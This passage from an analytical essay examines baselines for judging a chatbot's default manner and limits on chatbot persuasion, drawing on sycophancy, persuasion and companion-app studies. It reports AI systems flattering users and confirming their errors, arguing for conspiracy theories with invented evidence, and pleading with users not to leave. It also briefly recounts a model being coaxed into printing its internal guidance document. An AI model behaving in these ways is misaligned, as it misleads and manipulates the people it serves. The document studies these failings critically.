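Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the ranked feed showed angrier posts. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot flatters people too much also needs a baseline, but it has none nearly as convenient as a chronological feed.

### Why newest-first worked as a baseline

A chronological feed follows a simple rule, newest posts first, and users can check that it does by reading the timestamps, without seeing the company's code. The rule is the same for everyone and has no weights that staff could adjust to favour a publisher or a kind of post. Users could therefore ask for their old timeline back, and researchers could measure what ranking had changed. A court considering a legal duty to offer a feed without profiling, which a later section covers, had an existing example of one.

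Newest-first order is still not neutral. Suppose a woman follows one newspaper that posts 40 times a day and 19 friends who each post once. If she reads the latest 20 posts in the evening, about 14 will probably come from the newspaper, although it is only one of the 20 accounts she chose. The order also puts a remark from ten minutes ago above yesterday's wedding announcement. Whether a post is true doesn't affect its position, and in a 2020 experiment chronological order raised people's exposure to untrustworthy sources. Although everyone gets the same rule, what they see depends on whom they follow and, where the feed includes reposts, on what those accounts repost.

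Newest-first was still a good baseline because its biases are known and don't change from month to month. Using it as a baseline doesn't imply that feeds should be sorted that way.

A chatbot has no equivalent starting point. A company can remove the ranking from a feed and still have other people's posts to show, but a chatbot can't reply without its training.

### One business plan, three replies

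Suppose Leila, a nurse, wants to open a café with her savings of £36,000. Her plan assumes fixed costs of £9,000 a month, £3 earned on each customer after ingredients, and 25 days open a month. She needs 120 customers a day to break even and has assumed 130. In her paragraph on competitors, she mentions that the café across the road gets about 60. She pastes the plan into a chatbot and writes, "Can you improve this? I'm handing in my notice on Friday."

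| Manner | Reply, above the revised plan |
|---|---|
| Warm | "What a lovely idea, and the menu really stands out! I've made the opening more inviting. You could add a line on how you'll reach 130 customers a day, since a lender may ask. Good luck on Friday!" |
| Task-only | "Revised plan below. I shortened the summary and moved the costs into a table." |
| Blunt | "Don't hand in your notice yet. You need 120 customers a day to break even, and the café across the road gets 60. With 60 you'd lose £4,500 a month, and your savings would last eight months." |

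All three replies fit the facts in the plan, but they discourage Leila to very different degrees. The warm reply treats the main weakness as a matter of presentation. The task-only reply leaves it out, and Leila may well take that as approval, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did with neutral replies. The blunt reply opens with the weakness and advises her on a decision she had announced but not asked about.

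Better forecasting wouldn't settle which reply is right. Suppose Leila's café has a 70% chance of failing, which would lose her all £36,000 of her savings. Her expected loss is 0.7 × £36,000 = £25,200, so with a 30% chance of success, succeeding has to be worth at least £84,000 to her to offset it. It might be, if she has wanted a café for twenty years and dreads going back to the ward, but none of that is in the plan. Strongly discouraging people like Leila by default makes sense only if success is worth less than that to most of them.

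### The model before personality training

The base model has no settled manner to compare a default with, though it looks like the obvious counterpart of an unranked feed. Small details of the prompt affect whether it continues Leila's plan or writes a bank manager's rejection letter, so two testers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Most users can't try it. It also has values of a sort, because it reproduces attitudes from the writing the company collected.

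The comparison works much better when it isolates one step of training. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models before and after they were trained to sound warmer. The warmer versions were about 40% more likely to reinforce a user's incorrect beliefs, and the effect was strongest when the user's message expressed sadness. They did almost as well as the originals on two standard tests of ability, so the difference was not simply due to a general loss of ability.

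This qualifies the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a reply's tone made no significant difference to the harm. They varied the tone of replies that already took a side, but training a model to be warm may also change which side it takes. A warm default that doesn't flatter may still be possible, but a company would have to test for flattery after the warmth training.

A comparison with the original models can show only what the extra training changed. The originals were chat models whose developers had already shaped how they talked, and some may have been too agreeable from the start.

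### A terse, task-only manner

Anyone can produce this baseline in a few seconds by telling a chatbot to do only what they ask and add no comments. A tester can send the same hundred business plans to the default and to the terse version, then count the compliments, warnings and pieces of unrequested advice in each set of replies, and other people can repeat the test. Of the candidates, this baseline comes closest to being as convenient as a newest-first feed.

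A terse chatbot is a less neutral baseline than it looks, because a terse version of a sycophantic model may still accept a false premise in a question. Answering tersely also means assuming that a request fully describes what the person needs, which is usually true of someone who wants a recipe in grams.

### A published specification

A company can also write down how its chatbot should behave and let outsiders compare the replies with the text. OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 because, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), people should be able to understand and discuss the practical choices behind a model's behaviour. The early-2025 version described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, but a company could instead choose a brisk or sceptical style.

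OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an outside commentary, describes it as a chain of command with added rules for safety and performance. Default style has little authority, so users and developers can easily override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the assistant's "best guess" when no one has stated a preference. It separates defaults the model may adjust based on hints in the conversation, such as tone, from those it should depart from only on explicit instruction, such as truthfulness and objectivity. When warmth conflicts with honesty, the model should be polite but avoid white lies that could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest.

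Under these rules, a reader could fault the warm reply to Leila as sycophantic. Choosing between the other two is harder, since neither is untrue and under the Spec the assistant should be both direct and warm. OpenAI's business plan example is about a tobacco company. OpenAI approves a reply that gets on with the plan and rejects one that starts with ethical questions for the founder. It uses the example to illustrate intellectual freedom and being non-judgmental. Many people share those values, but some, such as a lung specialist, might still prefer the rejected reply because of the harm smoking does.

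Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on the model's judgement and less on rules, although it excludes even white lies, a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep with their friends. The trusted, caring person it holds up as an example would surely mention the 60 customers to Leila. Caring people disagree about whether such a person would also tell her not to resign, so it is harder to check a reply against the constitution. Still, a published text is a far better baseline than a leaked one. The programmer Simon Willison described on his blog how Richard Weiss, shortly before the constitution came out, got Claude Opus 4.5 to print a document of 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that it called its "Soul overview". Weiss was used to Claude models inventing parts of their instructions, so he had reason to wonder whether this text was real.

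Microsoft AI released its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) in September as a draft for public consultation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page code should guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so it would be unfair to mark down today's models for departing from it. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the code's core philosophy as putting people first. The rules highlighted in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) forbid models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. These rules matter a good deal for safety but offer little help with a case like Leila's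 café.

The companies also disagree about questions that affect a chatbot's personality. In an essay Willison quoted that month, Suleyman wrote that we should not treat models as though they have feelings, preferences or rights. Anthropic's constitution treats Claude's moral status as an open question. If a user apologises to a chatbot for shouting at it, a reply that suits one position may not suit the other.

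A specification is useful as a baseline only if somebody checks models against it. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an outside audit in which, for the most part, a developer's model answers prompts and then judges whether its own answers comply with that developer's specification. A model that fails by its own judgment clearly has a problem, but a pass is weaker evidence because a model that misreads a rule when answering may misread it the same way when judging.

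Specifications also change. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. That is reasonable for a working document, but it weakens the Spec as a baseline, because OpenAI can remove a discrepancy by editing the text, whereas Twitter could not have redefined "newest" to match its ranked feed. OpenAI publishes its edits, so outsiders can still compare a model with an older version.

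### The previous version of the model

When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it said the earlier version it restored had "more balanced behavior". The difference between the two versions was clear enough for OpenAI to act within days. The comparison showed that the update was worse, but not whether the earlier version also flattered people too much.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the manner of ChatGPT's "Instant" models in just over four months of 2026:

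| Date | Model | Change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of replies |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |

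Every entry describes the new manner relative to an older one. Each change may well have been an improvement, but a company that compares each version only with the last can miss a slow drift. If every update makes a model 5% more agreeable and testers accept each rise, after five updates the model is 28% more agreeable than at the start (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

The remedy is to keep one old version and compare every new one with it. A company can do this easily, but users often can't. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March. GPT-4o remained available for the time being through the API, the service through which developers use the models, so outside researchers could keep testing it.

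### A default chosen by public input

A company that doesn't want to choose the values itself could ask the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to do this with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. GPT-4o supplied one of the replies, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions about how best to answer. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Spec.

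OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of replies, a random ranking would have scored 50%, so the result is good but leaves plenty of disagreement. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec's text.

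OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes. In one, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The release notes for the Spec's 12 September 2025 update mention "several other improvements based on public input" in an entry about the sections on safety limits and truth-seeking. The update also expanded the guidance on default personality, but the separate entry for that change doesn't mention the public.

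OpenAI published the data, so anyone can compare a model's replies with the participants' rankings. The method has an advantage over thumbs-up ratings because participants judged replies to prompts that OpenAI had selected, not to their own questions. Leila may prefer the warm reply because it praises her idea, but a stranger reading the same three replies has less reason to prefer it.

The result still reflects OpenAI's values as well as the participants', because the company chose the prompts, generated the options and decided which changes to accept. Participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI did not check with them that the final wording was what they had meant. OpenAI also acknowledges that some of their disagreements reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone". Combining the rankings produces a default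 for such cases, but it also applies to the people in the minority.

### Whether a plain manner is neutral enough

OpenAI argues that a default can't avoid values, because deciding what "helpful and safe" means depends on values, and even a more intelligent model would need someone to decide which trade-offs to make. Leila's three replies and the adjectives in the Spec support this view.

Even if all of this is true, there is still a good case for a plain, task-only manner. A plain reply will suit nearly everyone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula. A plain manner also gives the company fewer ways to influence people. Newest-first was neutral in the same limited sense, because it favoured frequent posters but gave Twitter's staff no way to promote a particular one. And a sensible plain reply to Leila could include the important fact and leave the decision to her: "Revised plan below.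 You need 120 customers a day to break even, and you say the café across the road gets 60."

That is probably a better reply than any of the three in the table. But it is no longer task-only, because Leila asked for a better plan and the chatbot volunteered bad news. Someone had to decide that it should, and must also decide whether it should mention her pension or ask if the hospital would take her back. Sorting posts by time never raises such questions. The stakes can also be much higher than a café. From people's responses to one conversation in OpenAI's exercise, a researcher inferred that they would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. A task-only chatbot would answer the question as asked, without addressing that sign.

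So a plain manner is close to neutral for formulas and recipes, but not for resignations or illness. It is still a useful baseline in the harder cases, provided that testers also read the replies. If the default praises 60 weak business plans out of 100 and the plain version praises 5, the company knows how much praise its default adds and can debate whether 60 is too many. But if both versions leave out the 60 customers across the road, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

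## Setting limits on persuasion by a system that writes its own messages

A feed can promote an argument only if somebody has already posted it. Suppose Tom opposes a higher minimum wage because his sister runs a bakery and says she couldn't afford it. Twitter's ranking software could search the day's posts for one likely to hold his attention, but if nobody had written about small bakeries, changing the ranking weights wouldn't create a post about them. A chatbot can write one for him, and when he answers that his sister would have to cut her Saturday staff, it can write another that addresses that concern.

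Attitude shifts measured on X show that feeds influence opinion too, but they do it by selecting posts, so a company can reduce its feed's influence by changing which posts people see. Because a chatbot writes its own messages, the company that runs it has to decide what it may try to talk people into, and whether it may do so when nobody asked.

### What changes when the product writes the words

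In a feed, a post in favour of the wage rise appears among other people's posts, some of which disagree with it, so Tom may scroll down to an economist's objection. A chatbot's reply appears on its own, so he sees the other side only if the chatbot includes it or he looks elsewhere. He may also be less guarded with a chatbot. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer more than one voice, cites evidence that people resist an unwelcome view less when it comes from a chatbot, because they think a chatbot is less biased and less intent on persuading them. That could make chatbots good at correcting mistakes, but also at selling things. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that people can scroll past a sponsored search result or install an ad blocker because ordinary online advertisements are separate from the content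 around them. But a single sentence in a chatbot's reply could be both advice and an advertisement.

A single model also talks to a very large number of people. Newspaper columnists make mistakes about the minimum wage in both directions, so some of the mistakes cancel out, but a chatbot that leans slightly one way does so in every conversation on the subject. *Personality and Persuasion*, a One Useful Thing newsletter article about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, makes a similar point about a chatbot's manner. A change that looked minor to the company altered how the chatbot behaved with millions of users.

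Milli and colleagues could collect both the tweets that Twitter's feed showed and others it left out. Chatbot conversations are private, so nobody outside the company that runs a chatbot can collect the replies it gave to other people, and there is no list of the replies it might have given instead.

It is also harder for a chatbot company to shift responsibility for the words its model produces. When BuzzFeed's divisive list did well on Facebook, Facebook could say that BuzzFeed had written it and that users had chosen to share it. A chatbot company trained the model that produced every word of a reply. It can sometimes fairly hold the user responsible, as when a student asks for a one-sided speech for a debating club, or another business that gave the model its own instructions. But a default applies when nobody has given any instructions, and the company can't then shift responsibility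 to anyone else.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on each of 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid. The effects below are differences in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

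Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). This comparison measures fairly directly how much the ability to reply adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness, though a conversation also takes longer and contains more words.

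The researchers then looked for what made some conversations more persuasive than others. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, although many people fear that chatbots will tailor arguments to each person's psychology. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, moving people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as it could.

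But the models were less accurate when told to argue with facts. Across all the conversations, fact-checking software rated 81% of their claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to argue with facts and 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The errors don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the errors is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs short of accurate ones.

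One of the training methods closely resembles a feed's ranking system, except that the chatbot writes the options during the conversation, for one reader. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one this model scored highest. The method made openly available models 2.32 points more persuasive, and it made a small one that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained heavily, perhaps because those models' possible replies were too similar.

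The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o may be the most useful one for anyone choosing a default. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims rated accurate was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.59 points of persuasiveness. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, but nothing suggests that the company set out to make the model more persuasive, so a company can evidently change this trait a good deal without meaning to.

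*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested persuasion in real election campaigns. People in the United States, Canada and Poland had conversations of three to five rounds with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personal qualities. In all three countries, the models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) calls this result uncomfortable because models can spread errors unevenly even when instructed to be truthful.

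### People against machines

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite competitive debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare, and the best performer could win £1,000. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Extra coaching, which let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations, didn't significantly improve their results.

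The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in these experiments, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

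Given these results, the default reply length matters more than it seems to. A company may choose long, thorough replies because many users find them helpful, but on a contested subject they probably also make the chatbot more persuasive, whichever side it favours.

However, it is not settled whether emphasizing facts makes chatbots more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave models released in 2025 by four companies the same instruction to argue with information. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive but GPT-4.1 clearly less so. The models were still strong persuaders. Conversations with them raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

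### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

Persuasion can also do people good. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with a chatbot made people less convinced of a conspiracy theory they believed, and the effect lasted at least two months. The result attracted a lot of attention because people rarely give up such beliefs when argued with. According to One Useful Thing, a follow-up traced the effect to relevant facts and evidence that addressed each person's own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories that are still developing.

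A chatbot that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory with facts chosen for that person might also talk someone into one with claims that merely look factual. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants about the deception and used a second conversation to correct the false claims. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale.

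| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | up 13.6 | down 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | up 11.9 | down 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | up 4.6 | down 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 | down 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 | down 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | up 20.9 | down 18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no clear difference. A plain instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the helpful one almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model started looking for accurate evidence and ended up arguing against the theory. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three recent models promoted the theory as asked, although their instructions explicitly permitted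 them to invent evidence.

Participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, they found its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more than among people whose chatbot had argued against the theory. Cheng and colleagues found similar results for sycophancy, and the reason may be similar, since these participants had picked theories they already half believed. User ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect that a chatbot is misleading people. Encouragingly, the corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

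The accurate-arguments version still raised belief by 4.6 points, and only about 6% of its claims were clearly false. A model can mislead by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out context, and checking each sentence won't catch that.

### Whether manner or information does the persuading

Stories and rapport mostly did not persuade people better than facts in these experiments, which suggests that a likeable manner was not the main reason the AI was persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, models told to reframe an issue in moral terms, or to listen patiently as canvassers do, were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. In the contest with experts, slowing the AI down made it less convincing. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell only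 about half as much. People also thought the slower AI seemed more human.

Pretending to be a person doesn't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive either. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and found no difference in how much it persuaded them.

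A chatbot's personality can do harm even when its facts are right, because personality affects which facts it mentions. A chatbot disposed to agree will find Tom the evidence that supports his view, and training for warmth can make a model more likely to confirm a user's mistakes. Personality also affects how much people like and use a chatbot. One Useful Thing describes a version of Meta's Llama 4 that answered a request for a riddle with emojis, praise and a riddle that made no sense. The person judging preferred this to another model's correct but duller answer. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

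Changing what people do may also work differently from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. It found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss some of a chatbot's influence on behaviour, including on whether the user closes the app.

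### Pleading at goodbye and teasing at the end of replies

Feeds keep people by loading another post whenever they reach the bottom. Some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave, so a chatbot can respond to their leaving in a way a feed can't. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and more often in long conversations.

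They then tested six companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of support. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies. Some companions tried to keep the user from leaving by saying it was too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, or behaving as though they would suffer. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did. The farewells came from a simulated user after a very short chat, so the figures show how the apps behave towards a near-stranger and may be different for someone who has used one for a year.

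To test whether this works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges and said how likely they were to stop using such an app.

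| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
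| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In about three quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. An engagement measure would count each of those messages as extra use. The experiment exaggerates the effect because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have been in a hurry, but it perhaps also understates the effect because none of them had any attachment to the companion.

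People rated the message that kept them longest as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them any more likely to want to quit. A company could learn from complaints and cancellations to stop its companions from grabbing people by the arm, but not to drop "one more thing". An A/B test on time spent would favor using that line everywhere.

General-purpose assistants have a milder version of the same habit. OpenAI said in its release notes for 16 March 2026 that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". It didn't say there how common the phrases had been or where they came from. Training on users' reactions could plausibly produce them without anyone intending it, because users tend to answer a reply that ends with a hook.

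A chatbot can offer more help without using a hook. After revising the café plan for Leila, the nurse, it might add "I can also put the costs in a spreadsheet", which she can accept or decline. If it ended instead with "There's one mistake that sinks most new cafés. Want to know what it is?", that would be a hook, because the chatbot would be holding back something that belonged in the answer. Like the companion's "one more thing", this ending relies on the user's curiosity.

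### Where chatbots have the easier job

Some of the problems that made feeds hard to manage are smaller for chatbots, because people usually open an assistant to get something done. When someone asks for help with a tax form, the conversation can end once they have it. Many people open a feed just to see what is there, so the platform has much less information for deciding how long they ought to stay.

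Publishers and politicians also study a feed's ranking and write for it. After Facebook gave comments more weight in its ranking, BuzzFeed and the Polish parties changed what they posted, or at least said that they had to. A chatbot's replies don't compete with one another for an audience, and they give columnists no reason to write more angrily. This advantage may not last, because sellers have a strong incentive to learn what makes a chatbot recommend them.

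The chatbot developer's most important advantage is being able to change the message itself. Facebook could move a misleading post down the feed but couldn't rewrite it to be accurate. Adding one instruction made GPT-4o's arguments far more accurate and much less effective at spreading conspiracy theories. The same control would let a developer promote its own views, which is one reason to write the limits down and let other people test them.

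### Paid experiments and ordinary use

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most people would rather not do in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues advertised for participants on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for a conversation. The advertisement reached 8,253 users, but the user sent a second message in only 73 conversations, which is under 1%. The researchers also surveyed twelve experts, whose median estimate was that a video advertisement would have about 14% of its experimental effect in real life. Nobody gave a similar figure for chatbots, and it could be higher or lower.

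The uncertainty affects the paper's headline estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. The estimate assumes that the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect and that the advertisement keeps 1%, the lowest answer any expert gave. With the median answer of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per voter, much less than the chatbot.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the contest with experts five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Lin and colleagues' study also differed from most conversations because its participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

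All this is a strong objection to the idea that a campaign could win an election by using a chatbot to persuade voters. It is a weaker reason to ignore a chatbot's default slant, because an assistant already has users, some of whom ask about politics, and doesn't need to recruit them. Suppose 10 million people ask an assistant about a disputed tax in the month before a vote, and its slant changes the mind of one in 500. That would move 20,000 people in the same direction. These numbers are invented, and an assistant that nobody has told to persuade could have an effect close to zero. Most of the experiments here measure what models can do when told to persuade, so they give a company reason to check its default but don't show what it would find. It is also unclear whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it.

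### Limits a default could carry, and how to check them

A default could rule out unrequested advocacy, meaning attempts to move the user towards one side of a question on which informed people disagree. The limit should be worded so that a chatbot can still volunteer some unwelcome facts. Telling Leila that the café across the road gets 60 customers a day helps her with her goal, and the number comes from her own plan. Telling her that nurses have a duty to stay in their jobs would be advocacy. To check the limit, testers could send several hundred requests that touch on a contested subject without asking for an opinion, such as "summarise this minimum wage bill", and count the replies that take a side. They should repeat the test with users who mention supporting or opposing the bill, since an agreeable model may lean towards the user's view.

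A company needs to measure how a chatbot changes people's beliefs and behaviour, as well as count the manipulative techniques in its messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, measured both for Gemini 3 Pro. It defines manipulation as influence that gets round a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded in changing beliefs and behaviour. A company could borrow the study's method, which recorded beliefs before and after a conversation and compared the change with that of people who had read information cards. In the study, both the cards and the model favoured one side. To test an ordinary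 default personality, a company would want balanced cards and a model with no instructions to persuade.

Some users will ask for one-sided arguments, and a default personality can reasonably provide them as long as they are accurate. Testers can extract the factual claims and check them with automated ratings, which agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers in the 2025 experiments. They should report results separately for left-wing and right-wing positions, because Lin and colleagues found that errors can be concentrated on one side. Since a reply can mislead with true statements, testers could also quiz readers on well-established facts after the conversation, and they should fail any reply that leaves people more confident of something false.

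A default could also supply some of the opposing arguments that a conversation with a chatbot lacks. On a contested question, the first reply could be fairly short and include the strongest point on each side, and the user could ask for more. People who hold each view can judge whether the reply states their case fairly, and software can count the claims made for each side. But some users will get less detail than they wanted from the first reply. The default also should not apply to questions the evidence has settled, such as whether the Earth is flat.

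A ban on appeals to stay is the easiest of these limits to check, because De Freitas and colleagues have already shown how to do it, by saying goodbye many times and reading the answers. Flourish's record shows that a companion can pass, but 200 clean answers don't rule out occasional failures. By a standard rule of thumb, if a test finds no failures in n attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is 1.5%. An app that receives a million farewells a day could be answering up to 15,000 of them with appeals to stay. To lower that bound to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 clean answers, and they should include long conversations and accounts with months of history. The ban needs an exception for goodbyes that suggest the user may be thinking of suicide. The chatbot should ask about it, and testers should check that it does.

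Testing for teasers takes more judgement. A tester can accept the offer at the end of a reply, read what comes next, and decide whether it belonged in the original answer. If the user is planning a café, an offer to put the costs in a spreadsheet passes, but an offer to reveal the mistake that causes most new cafés to close fails, because the original answer should have included it.

OpenAI's Model Spec already includes something close to two of these limits. OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025 and one called "Respect real-world ties" in October. The October section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. It has the highest level of authority in the Spec, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

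Outsiders can run most of these tests with ordinary accounts, but they can't read real conversations, for good reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts from their contest with experts, because the rest often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Companies can study their own logs, and could publish counts of farewells and teasers without publishing anyone's messages. They would need to repeat the tests after each update, because the two versions of GPT-4o that differed so much in persuasiveness and accuracy had the same name.

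## Estimating how many users will keep the default

If nine in ten users keep a default, any mistake in it affects all of them, and a better preset in the settings menu will help very few. A company therefore needs a rough estimate of how many users will keep the default. Companies also cite this number as evidence that people like the default, but that is a much less reliable use of it.

### Why people keep what they get

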